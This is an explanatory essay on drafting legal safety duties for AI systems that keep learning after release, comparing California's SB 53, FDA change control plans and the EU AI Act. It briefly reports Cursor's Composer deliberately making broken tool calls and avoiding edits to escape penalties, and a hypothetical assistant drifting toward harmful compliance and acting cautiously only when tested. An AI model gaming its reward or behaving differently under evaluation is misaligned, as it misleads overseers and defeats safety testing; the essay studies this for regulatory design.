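# Drafting AI Safety Duties for Systems That Keep Learning After Release

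## Why a duty written for a fixed model can lapse when the system learns

Continual learning means that an AI system's behaviour changes after release because of what it encounters in use. The system may keep notes that it consults later, its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) may change, or both. Most AI safety duties are written for systems that do not change in this way. A developer tests a model, publishes or files the results, and then sells access to that same model. If the model keeps learning, customers will eventually be using a system that nobody has tested, even though the developer may have met every duty.

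Lawyers, regulators and researchers have proposed several ways to write duties that would not lapse when a system learns. They disagree about whether anyone can bound what a learning system will become, and whether anyone except the developer can check. Both disputes stem from how companies test models now.

### Train, freeze, test, release

A developer normally trains a large language model, fixes its weights, tests the fixed model or hands it to outside evaluators, and then releases it. The model doesn't train while people are using it. To update it, the company collects feedback, trains a new version out of public view, and tests that version before swapping it in.

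Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that the freezing step is easy to miss. If a government institute tests a model and writes a report, the report describes the model in the laboratory. It is useful to the public only because customers get the same model. Once the model learns from its users, they use a series of changed versions, and the report has what Barez calls a "half-life".

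*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, uses *z* for the system's state, meaning everything that shapes its next output and can change in use, including weights, memory, retrieval index and prompts. The answer to a request *x* is a random draw from a distribution p(· | *z*, *x*). Evaluators sample from that distribution at the release state, *z*₀. A frozen system is still at *z*₀ in every later conversation, so their findings hold for every user on every day. But if the system learns, *z* changes with experience, and the findings remain true only of *z*₀.

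Suppose evaluators send 1,000 harmful requests and the model complies with 10. They can conclude with 95% confidence that the compliance rate at release is between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%. Sending more requests would narrow that range, but it wouldn't show what the rate will be six months later if the model keeps learning.

An old result still has some value, because a system that has changed only a little probably behaves much as it did. But a narrow change in training can have wide effects on behaviour, and Pacchiardi and colleagues collect several examples. Fine-tuning (further training on a small, specific set of data) on particular bad behaviours has made models misbehave in unrelated settings. Rewarding one model for a "Nerdy" conversational style made it talk more about goblins. Developers and researchers trained these models deliberately, so the cases show that such side effects are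 possible, but not how often ordinary use would produce them.

Monitoring after release does not fully solve the problem either. Companies filter inputs and outputs, and sometimes run a second model that reads the first one's written reasoning. They calibrate these monitors on the version they tested before release. If the system then changes, a monitor may flag things the system now handles properly, or miss a kind of failure that did not exist when the company calibrated the monitor.

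### Where the learning is kept

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems into levels by where they keep what they learn. A frozen system keeps nothing, so each query is independent of the last. At the first level of learning, the system builds up information within a session, so that its twentieth answer depends on the nineteen exchanges before it, and loses that information when the session ends. At the next level, the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions, while its weights stay fixed. Examples include chatbot memory, "skills" (instructions that an agent saves and reuses), and searchable document collections that the system can add to. At the last level, the system's parameters change after release in response to experience. One product can combine several levels, and a provider can run the external store and the parameter updates separately for each user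 or centrally for everyone.

Barez uses a narrower definition that counts only changes to the weights as continual learning, because someone can delete a harmful stored document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Further learning can also overwrite the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests, since it is stored in the same weights without protection. This is a good reason to prescribe different remedies for memory and weights, but a weaker reason to exclude memory from a duty, since an output affects the person receiving it in the same way whichever part of the state produced it. Even the first level has caused problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work in which long conversations degraded a model's abilities and weakened its safeguards.

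### What is in use in late 2026

Learning within a session is universal in chat products, and storage between sessions is now common. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained early in 2026 that Claude's apparent memory of a user is a separate database, which the model consults much as it would an attached file. Lindh's *Introducing Projects* describes a product launched in September 2026 by Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. The product keeps context over months of work and assigns tasks to thousands of subordinate agents. A system like that can behave quite differently in its fourth month than in its first, even if its weights never change.

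Updating a model's weights after release is still mostly a research topic, at least for general-purpose models. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an undated essay, stated that no frontier model could learn by changing its weights during use. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes deployed systems that collect logs for more than a year and often don't improve. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has started a company with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. This suggests that two people well placed to know consider the problem unsolved. Narrow software is further along. MVTec offers continual learning in its image-recognition tools for factories, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (June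 2026).

Barez wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still "pretty far" off for frontier models, but one commercial product already comes close. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. (Daily Dose of Data Science, a tutorial site, dates the account to March 2026.) Cursor serves a version of the model to users, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from their sessions, turns their responses into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, runs the result through its test suites, and deploys it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports a shorter cycle for an earlier Cursor model, which suggests code as the programmer types. With more than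 400 million requests a day to learn from, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next step.

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new versions that a provider releases as continual learning, because they are interested in systems that adapt on their own. Composer does change through new versions, each tested before release. But what users do in the morning determines how the model behaves that evening, and this is the feature that matters to anyone drafting a duty. With a release every five hours, an outside evaluator who took three weeks to write a report would be describing a model about a hundred versions old.

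Research has moved beyond retraining models on feedback. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its marked answers to mathematics practice problems, and a limited number of chances to run itself. They blocked every form of training, so the model had to work out what was going wrong, write new values into its weights by its own reasoning, and test them. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. Over eight sessions, it withdrew its edit five times, when the tests did not support it. Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 9-billion-parameter model submitted one that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

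This was a fairly contained laboratory experiment. Each session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. The edited model also ran out of room for its answer less often, which suggests that the edits repaired a particular fault (in one problem, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times). The experiment is relevant to law because the procedure needed so few resources. Fan and colleagues report that the sessions behind the largest gains each took a few hours on a single graphics processor, with no training run for a regulator to notice or count.

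### A hypothetical assistant that learns every night

Barez gives the example of a coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights update whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators confirm that it refuses to write malware. Barez describes three ways their findings could go out of date over six months of learning, even without an attacker. CodeBot may absorb exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It may meet many users who protest when it refuses, most of them legitimately, and drift toward complying because that satisfies people. Or it may learn to behave more cautiously whenever a conversation looks like a test, so repeating the tests would not reveal the problem.

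These are scenarios, but two milder cases have been observed in Composer. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had called a software tool incorrectly, and Composer began to make deliberately broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example carried no penalty. Later it began asking the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had stepped in. Cursor's staff caught the second fault through monitoring, and they corrected the reward in both cases. The account describes damage to usefulness, not to safety. But the mechanism is the same as in Barez's scenario about refusals, in which the reward comes from what users do and a behaviour that nobody wanted happens to score well.

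A hypothetical CodeBot, adapted from Barez's, makes it easier to compare legal designs. Its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, updates one shared set of weights every night from user feedback, and every customer gets the new weights in the morning. In legal terms, each customer is a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. CodeBot also keeps a separate memory for each customer, holding that customer's coding conventions, past corrections and standing permissions. An instance is one customer's running copy, with everything it has accumulated. In tests at release, CodeBot complied with 1% of harmful requests. That tested version is the baseline, and drift is the accumulated difference in behaviour between it and the current system.

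Now suppose that users' objections to refusals push the compliance rate up by 0.02 percentage points a night. After 180 nights, the rate is 4.6%, though an engineer would call none of the nightly changes significant. All 180 updates could pass a release test like the one Cursor describes, which is meant to catch a new version that is worse than the previous one, unless someone also compared each version with the baseline.

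Stored memory can also change how a system behaves. If a security firm's CodeBot has stored many notes that the firm's staff are authorized to attack the systems they mention, that instance might comply with 10% of harmful requests while the others comply with 4.6%. An inspector who tested the current weights with an empty memory would get an accurate figure for that setup but miss the higher rate at this firm.

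### What sets off a duty today

Existing statutes attach duties to an event: releasing a new model, making a large enough change to an old one, crossing a computing-power threshold, or placing a product on the market. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, uses the first three.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. CodeBot's provider therefore owes a report on the 180th morning only if CodeBot by then counts as "substantially modified", a term the Act's definitions section does not define. Large developers must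 publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers also owe the basic report, but they need not publish any such criterion.

A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A provider that promised a new report whenever the model's compliance with harmful requests doubled would therefore be bound by that promise until it openly withdrew it. But a provider could also write a criterion that applies to each update separately, which nightly learning would never meet.

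The computing threshold has a different weakness. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The legislature evidently recognized that models keep developing after their first training run. Suppose that CodeBot's original training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and each nightly update takes 10²³. After about a hundred nights, an ordinary update would push the total over the threshold and bring CodeBot under the Act. The threshold would have no further effect after that, because it determines which models the Act covers, not when anyone should reassess them. Self-editing of the kind Fan's team demonstrated would add very little to the count.

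New York's RAISE Act now has the same trigger for transparency reports as California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same duty on developers to describe when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power. The department may therefore eventually be able to define a substantial modification.

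In the European Union, the main event for a high-risk system is its placing on the market. Before that, the system must go through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. A later change can require a new assessment if it counts as a "substantial modification", a term that EU law, unlike California law, defines.

Some duties do not lapse when a model learns, because they do not depend on its version. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and a large developer must review its framework every year. But the annual review covers the framework and does not require anyone to retest the model, and most of the incidents the Act lists involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A CodeBot that had become four times as likely to help with ordinary malware could run for a long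 time without causing a reportable incident.

### The designs, and four questions to ask of each

Barez suggests limiting how far a model may measurably move from its tested state, requiring logs of what it learned, structurally separating the parts that learn from the parts that hold the safety training, and having regulators certify the system continuously while watching its behaviour in real time. Barez also hopes that researchers will learn to check the internal mechanisms behind refusal after every batch of updates, which would be quicker than sampling endless prompts, but acknowledges that the tools do not exist yet. Constant testing does not solve everything either, because a model that learns from its conversations can also learn from the tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to map and forecast how a system develops. They warn that some learning systems may be impossible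 to forecast, and they leave the legal side to future work.

The legal proposals, and the laws that already resemble them, come down to these:

- A regulator approves a change envelope in advance, meaning a set of future changes with their limits and tests, as medical-device regulators already do.
- The law treats learning that the provider planned and documented before the first assessment as part of the original product, which is the EU's rule for high-risk systems.
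- A regulator licenses the learning procedure (the data sources, update rule, tests and release gate) and does not assess each result.
- The law caps how fast or how far a system may change before someone must test it again.
- Providers must keep snapshots, which are stored copies of the state, and be able to return a deployed system to an earlier one.
- Duties attach to each deployment and not to the model, a route that the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend has analysed.
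- Legislators hold off, and officials inspect systems periodically until there is enough experience to legislate on.

The duties differ in what triggers them, who holds the evidence, what an outsider can check, and what sanction follows a breach.

SB 53 was not designed for models that learn nightly. If CodeBot's provider is a large developer, the provider itself sets the criterion that triggers the duty. It also holds nearly all the evidence: the nightly versions, the feedback they learned from and the test results. Outsiders can read the framework and the transparency report and can query the public product, but not another customer's instance. The legislature left out the annual third-party audits that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. SB 53 does protect certain employees who bring the Attorney General evidence of a specific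 and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the Act, and that may be the best chance of the drift coming to light without the company's cooperation. The sanction is a civil penalty, which the Attorney General enforces. To win one over the missing report, the Attorney General would have to show that 180 small updates added up to a substantial modification, probably by comparing the current model with the baseline. SB 53's provisions on transparency reports do not require the provider to have kept a copy of that baseline.

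## Approving a plan of changes in advance, as medical-device regulators do

Under SB 53, a developer writes its own test for when a model has changed enough to matter. American medical-device law lets a regulator take part in that decision before the device is first sold. The manufacturer can describe the changes it plans to make, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them together with the device.

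A company normally needs the FDA's authorization to sell a new medical device. Most AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, and new kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use De Novo classification. On every route, the FDA authorizes the version it reviewed. If the manufacturer later wants to make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to file another submission and wait for an answer, and approving planned changes in advance grew out of this problem.

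A rule that treats every change as a new product is tolerable for a pump that its maker redesigns every few years. Software that its maker could usefully retrain every month might need twelve submissions a year, so the maker may well decide not to retrain it. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes this outcome under similar European rules, where cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to freeze the model once the device is on sale. A frozen model slowly loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment change, so the rule can make patients less safe.

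### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the change envelope used for medical devices, in a discussion paper in April 2019. It authorized the first plans without waiting for legislation, as early as 2020 according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Congress wrote advance approval of change plans into law in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may attach conditions to the plan, including performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device stops working as intended. FDA staff noted in a webinar that the section covers all types of devices, not only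 software.

The detailed rules for AI are in guidance, which manufacturers may depart from if they can satisfy the statute another way. The FDA issued a draft in 2023 and the final text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), in December 2024. It reissued the document under the same title in August 2025 (FDA, 2025). Judging by the summary in Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the reissue keeps the same general scheme.

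### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that reads a patient's heart trace, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to use data collected after launch to reduce false alarms.

The first part of the manufacturer's plan, the description of modifications, lists each intended change, the reason for it and the performance it must reach. The manufacturer would write that it will retrain the model to cut the false-alarm rate significantly while keeping sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the software catches) within a stated margin of the original device's. The FDA recommends listing only a few changes, each specific enough to test.

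A plan can include retraining on new data of the same type to improve performance, accepting the same signal from new sources (such as another make of scanner), or tuning the device for a group of patients within the population it already serves. The device must keep the same intended use. The FDA also considers most changes to the more detailed "indications for use" too hard to judge in advance.

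The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers four things:

- **Data.** The manufacturer explains where new data will come from and how it will keep the test data away from training.
- **Retraining.** It identifies what may change in the model and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data.
- **Testing.** It fixes the measurements, the statistical methods and the pass marks in advance. It compares each new version both with the original device and with the last modified version.
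- **Release.** It describes how updates will reach users, how the labelling will change and how it will monitor the device afterwards. The FDA also asks whether there is a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

If a new version misses a pass mark and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out. Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that the final guidance added an exception, which allows the manufacturer to test again if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when a test server has broken down, but a firm under commercial pressure would also look for ways to use the exception to get a failed change approved.

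The third part is the impact assessment. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change individually, explains how the changes affect one another, and describes their cumulative effect. It also has to show that the tests in the protocol address the risks it identified.

In the intensive-care example, a retrained model that produces fewer false alarms and stays within the sensitivity margin can go straight to hospitals. The FDA then imagines that retraining unexpectedly enables the model to predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the manufacturer has to file a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. A plan therefore covers only the improvements that the manufacturer foresaw and knew how to measure.

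### Automatic and site-specific updates

The guidance explicitly covers devices that update themselves, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The agency will consider plans for such devices but regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates and asks them to discuss the idea with reviewers before submitting anything. The plan should state how often updates will happen, which can range from once a year to continuously.

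A plan can also let copies of a device change in different ways, but the manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify a local change. In another of the FDA's examples, software recommends ventilator settings, and the manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition at the hospitals where this is useful, while other hospitals keep the old version. In a variation on this example, the manufacturer cannot follow its protocol and has to test the software against a different reference standard (the source of correct answers). The manufacturer then probably needs a new submission, even though the plan lists the change, because it did not make the change in the way the FDA had agreed to.

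In theory, the scheme therefore covers both of CodeBot's ways of learning. The nightly update to the shared weights would be automatic and the same for everyone, while changes to each customer's memory would be automatic and local.

### What happens when a firm departs from its plan

Most of the evidence stays with the manufacturer. For each change, the manufacturer must generate the information it would otherwise have submitted to the FDA and keep it in its quality system, the documented procedures that device makers must maintain by law. The FDA does not routinely see these records when the change is made. If the manufacturer later files a submission for something else, it summarizes the changes made under the plan, but the agency does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. The FDA therefore relies mainly on inspections, along with reports of harm to patients, to check these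 changes.

Outsiders can see less than the regulator can. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, testing methods, performance requirements and how users will learn about updates, without revealing trade secrets. The label should tell users that the device has a change plan. A doctor can find out what the manufacturer promised to test, but not necessarily the results.

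A firm that makes a significant change outside its plan probably needs a new submission. If it goes ahead without one, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", the legal terms for products that nobody may sell, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. The FDA must also refuse premarket approval to a device and its plan if the manufacturing does not meet the quality rules. In some cases, it can withhold 510(k) clearance of a plan from a company with a poor record.

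The company's relationship with the agency may matter more in practice than seizures. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that a company in this industry earns much of its profit from its newest products, so it will soon need the regulator's approval again and has good reason not to be caught cheating on the last product. A drug or device maker feels this pressure without any court case. SB 53 creates no similar pressure, because a developer doesn't need permission to release its next model.

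Section 515C also requires a manufacturer that uses a device with a plan as its predicate to compare its own device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Later versions can serve as a predicate only once the FDA has cleared them in a further submission. Without this rule, a second manufacturer could match a version changed under the plan, and the standard would change without any reviewer looking at it.

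### Fibresolve, a plan in use

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease, without an invasive procedure. The FDA's original De Novo authorization of the software included a change plan. One document in the plan specifies the permitted types of modification, and another sets the method for making and checking them. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that Fibresolve's maker made under the plan.

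The performance limits required the updated software to meet the same overall statistical endpoints for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) as the original device. For subgroups of patients, it could not perform worse than the previous version by more than a certain margin. The company also had to make sure that no patient's data appeared in both the training set and the test set.

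The overall limits stay the same from one update to the next, as a drafter would want. But they are pass marks, so if the original device beat them comfortably, a later version could be noticeably worse and still pass. The subgroup limits change with each update because the company compares it with the version before it, so performance for a subgroup could gradually decline, as it could with CodeBot's nightly updates.

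Fibresolve is also a "locked" device, meaning it stays the same until the company replaces it with a new version. Its plan shows that a regulator and a company can agree on measurable limits and then apply them to a retrained model. The plan offers little guidance on a device that changes every night without a human decision.

### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have used this option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorized between 2023 and 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reported that 43 of the 794 devices they found (5.4%) had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a share of 16.7% for 2024 alone, or 28 devices out of 168, most of them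 in radiology. The two counts of plans are compatible, since 28 of the 43 could be from 2024. The percentages differ mainly because the studies counted very different numbers of AI devices.

Dabek and colleagues also checked what the public records disclose about each plan:

| Element of the plan | Share of plans whose records report it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
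| How users will be notified | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

For more than a quarter of these devices, there is no public account of the risks of the planned changes. The plans may still cover those risks, because reviewers may have seen pages that the public summary leaves out. Of the plans that described notification, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and 30% involved writing to users directly.

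Nobody has established why uptake is so low. Dabek and colleagues call it a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. When the final guidance came out, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that a plan takes substantial work at the start and might not speed up later changes, and that the FDA's reliance on private consultations could produce inconsistent advice and deter some companies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that a plan can contain only changes the manufacturer anticipates when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate them. This explanation bears more directly on learning systems. Some manufacturers may also just not want to retrain. None of these figures measures whether devices with plans are safer than devices without them.

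### Other countries

The idea has spread to other regulators. The UK's device regulator joined the FDA and Health Canada in 2023 to publish five guiding principles for change plans. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalized a technical document built on similar principles (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The document covers only software, keeps every change within the original intended use, and has the same three parts as the American plan. A manufacturer that wants to revise its plan will usually need a new authorization, although some jurisdictions may allow minor revisions without one. Japan has had its own scheme, IDATEN, since 2020. The authorities confirm a change plan, and the manufacturer then notifies them of each planned change instead of applying for approval. Under a rule like that, a system that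 learns every night would generate many notices, but officials would at least know that it was changing. The EU has a planned-change rule in its AI Act, and a proposed reform would add change plans to its device law.

### Generative devices strain the scheme

The FDA has begun to ask whether advance approval of planned changes works for devices built on large language models. In August 2026 it released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it describes as neither draft guidance nor a policy change. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency has since made AI guidance one of its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Covington expects formal policy on generative devices to take months or years.

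One difficulty is that a device can change without the manufacturer changing it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the sources of change that concern the FDA: the manufacturer's own updates, the model's continuing evolution, and updates by the outside company that supplies the underlying model. That supplier has made no commitment to the FDA under the manufacturer's plan. Covington reports that the FDA's position is that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whatever it contains. The FDA is asking what contracts and technical controls would let manufacturers detect a supplier's update and respond to it.

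Testing is also difficult because a person can ask a language model anything. DHInsights quotes the FDA as conceding that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". The agency suggests testing such devices the way doctors are examined, by sampling their competence. It also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) warmly supports that trade, though Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions and has been arguing for it since 2024. Innolitics says the manufacturer would test a modified device on the same capabilities as before sale and compare the results with the original ones.

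Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful. In Lenz's experience, the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to make this kind of trade, despite having suggested it before. Current quality rules also require fresh verification when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change. The discussion paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should derive pass marks for a device whose outputs vary. This gap is serious for anyone who wants to borrow the design, because a change plan without pass marks doesn't limit how far the device can change.

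### A specimen clause for CodeBot

The device scheme can nevertheless supply most of a duty for general-purpose models. The following clause is the author's own drafting and does not come from any bill:

> (1) A provider may release a changed version of a covered system without a new assessment if the change follows a change plan that the regulator has approved. (2) The plan must name the parts of the state that may change, the data they may learn from and how often they may change. It must also list the protected properties, with a test and the largest permitted departure from the baseline for each. (3) Before each release, the provider must test the new version against the baseline, using material not used in training. If instances keep their own memory, the provider must also test a random sample of instances with that memory in place. (4) If a version fails, the provider must not release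 it, and must find and correct the cause before releasing any later version. (5) The provider must keep the results and give them to the regulator on request. A release outside the plan counts as the release of an unassessed system.

CodeBot's provider might propose a plan in which the protected property is the rate of compliance with harmful requests, which was 1% at release, and the limit is 2%. Every night, the provider would send 10,000 fresh harmful requests to the new version. The whole 95% confidence interval for the compliance rate must lie below the limit, so CodeBot may comply with at most 172 of the requests.

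Suppose the true rate rises by 0.02 percentage points a night, as before. The first failure would probably come around the thirtieth night, when the true rate is about 1.6%. Without the plan, the rate reached 4.6% by the 180th night. Comparing each version with the previous night's would be almost useless, because the random error in comparing two such tests is about seven times the nightly rise.

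The 2% limit is workable only if the test is large enough. With only 1,000 requests, the same rule would allow CodeBot to comply with 11, and a version that had not drifted would fail about three nights in ten. A regulator that approved the limit without checking the sample size would have approved an unworkable rule, and the provider would soon ask for a looser limit.

Paragraph (4) is stricter than the FDA's rule because a nightly learner gets a new attempt every night. A version with a true rate of 1.6% fails this test only about one time in six. A provider that just tried again would probably release an equally permissive version the next morning, and the rate would keep drifting up until it came close to 2%. A provider that has to find the cause must look at the reward, as Cursor's staff did when Composer began avoiding edits.

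The security firm's instance, with its permissive stored notes, is harder to handle because a random sample of instances may well miss it. As the FDA's approach to local changes suggests, the plan could define a class of verified security firms, explain why their instances should behave differently, and give those instances their own limit and sample. But the provider would have to think of this class when it applied. Otherwise, the firm's instance would be in breach once its compliance rate passed 2%, even if the firm's staff were doing legitimate work.

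### Does the design depend on medicine?

Carpenter and Ezell give reasons to doubt that approval regulation can work outside medicine. They define it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. They argue that it depends on conditions that medicine meets but frontier AI often does not.

One condition for approval in advance is a defined product. A drug is a particular molecule, whereas CodeBot is a model, a set of prompts and a store of memories for each customer. The provider may also sell the same model inside other products. Another condition is that regulators can measure the risks. They know many drugs strain the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage and estimate its probability. Frontier AI may cause harms that nobody has listed, let alone assigned a probability.

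The regulator must also be able to observe the firm. Drug trials involve registration, hospitals and outside statisticians, and insurers generally pay only for recognized products, so a company would struggle to develop and sell a drug in secret. By contrast, CodeBot's provider could run its 10,000 requests five times in one night and keep the best result without anyone outside the company knowing.

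The argument about the product is the easiest to answer. Carpenter and Ezell note that in medicine the law itself helps define the regulated unit, through categories such as the "investigational new drug". A statute could likewise define the unit as a named service together with its entire state. The FDA is already moving in this direction by insisting on evaluating the finished device rather than the foundation model. This definition would not cover people who download a model's weights and retrain them, and a change plan would do little in that case.

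How much a regulator can observe depends partly on what the law requires. The statute could make providers register their plans, fix the tests in advance and file every result, including failures. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best when an industry has few firms, and only a few companies build frontier models. Someone would still have to confirm that the filed results were genuine. Device inspectors face the same problem, but device makers change their products far less often than the provider of an AI system that updates every night.

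The most serious objection concerns measurement. The reply is that tests can do less and still be adequate for a change plan than for full approval. To approve a drug, a regulator must judge whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Under the specimen clause, the regulator decides only whether the original assessment still describes the system, regardless of how good that assessment was. For that, it needs measurements that would probably move if the system had changed in an important way, and it can choose them without a complete list of possible harms.

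A medical-device plan lists what may change and requires everything else to stay within specification, and the device's intended use limits the whole plan. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and freezing everything its provider had not thought to mention would be pointless. The specimen clause therefore lists the properties that must hold steady and leaves the rest free to change. This helps, but it only partly replaces the protection of a device plan, because it doesn't cover harms that depend on an unlisted property.

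Suppose that, after four months of learning from programmers, CodeBot becomes very good at finding exploitable flaws in other companies' software but still complies with 1% of the listed harmful requests. Every nightly release would pass. In the FDA's intensive-care example, the manufacturer noticed its model's new ability and told the FDA because it wanted to advertise it. CodeBot's provider might have no reason to look for new abilities. A regulator could require it to search for them every few months, but neither the regulator nor the provider could set the pass mark in advance.

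## The EU rule that planned learning does not create a new product

An American device maker can rely on a change plan only after the FDA has approved it. The EU's AI Act also lets a provider plan changes in advance, but for most uses it classes as high-risk, the provider writes the plan and judges whether it is good enough.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the existing product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment. In both cases, the conformity assessment before sale covers areas such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

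### Articles 3(23) and 43(4) read together

Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The law then treats the result as a new system that needs a new conformity assessment, as explained in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Under the Commission's general guide to product law, however, the provider need not repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

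Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE gives the example of online learning from user feedback, which can qualify as long as the results stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

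The difference in wording between the two articles could decide cases. "Foreseen" in Article 3(23) is easy to satisfy, because anyone who sells a learning system can foresee that it will change. Article 43(4) requires changes to the system and its performance to be "pre-determined". If the documentation for a recruitment tool says only that the model will adapt to user feedback, the provider has foreseen learning but has hardly determined the outcome. If the tool then became less accurate for older applicants, a strict reading of "pre-determined" would put that change outside the plan. Annex IV supports this reading, since it requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant. No court has decided the point, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

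### When the rules start to apply

The main high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before, an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Legislators delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were running late. They also rewrote Article 43(3), which concerns products under other safety laws, but did not change Article 3(23) or Article 43(4).

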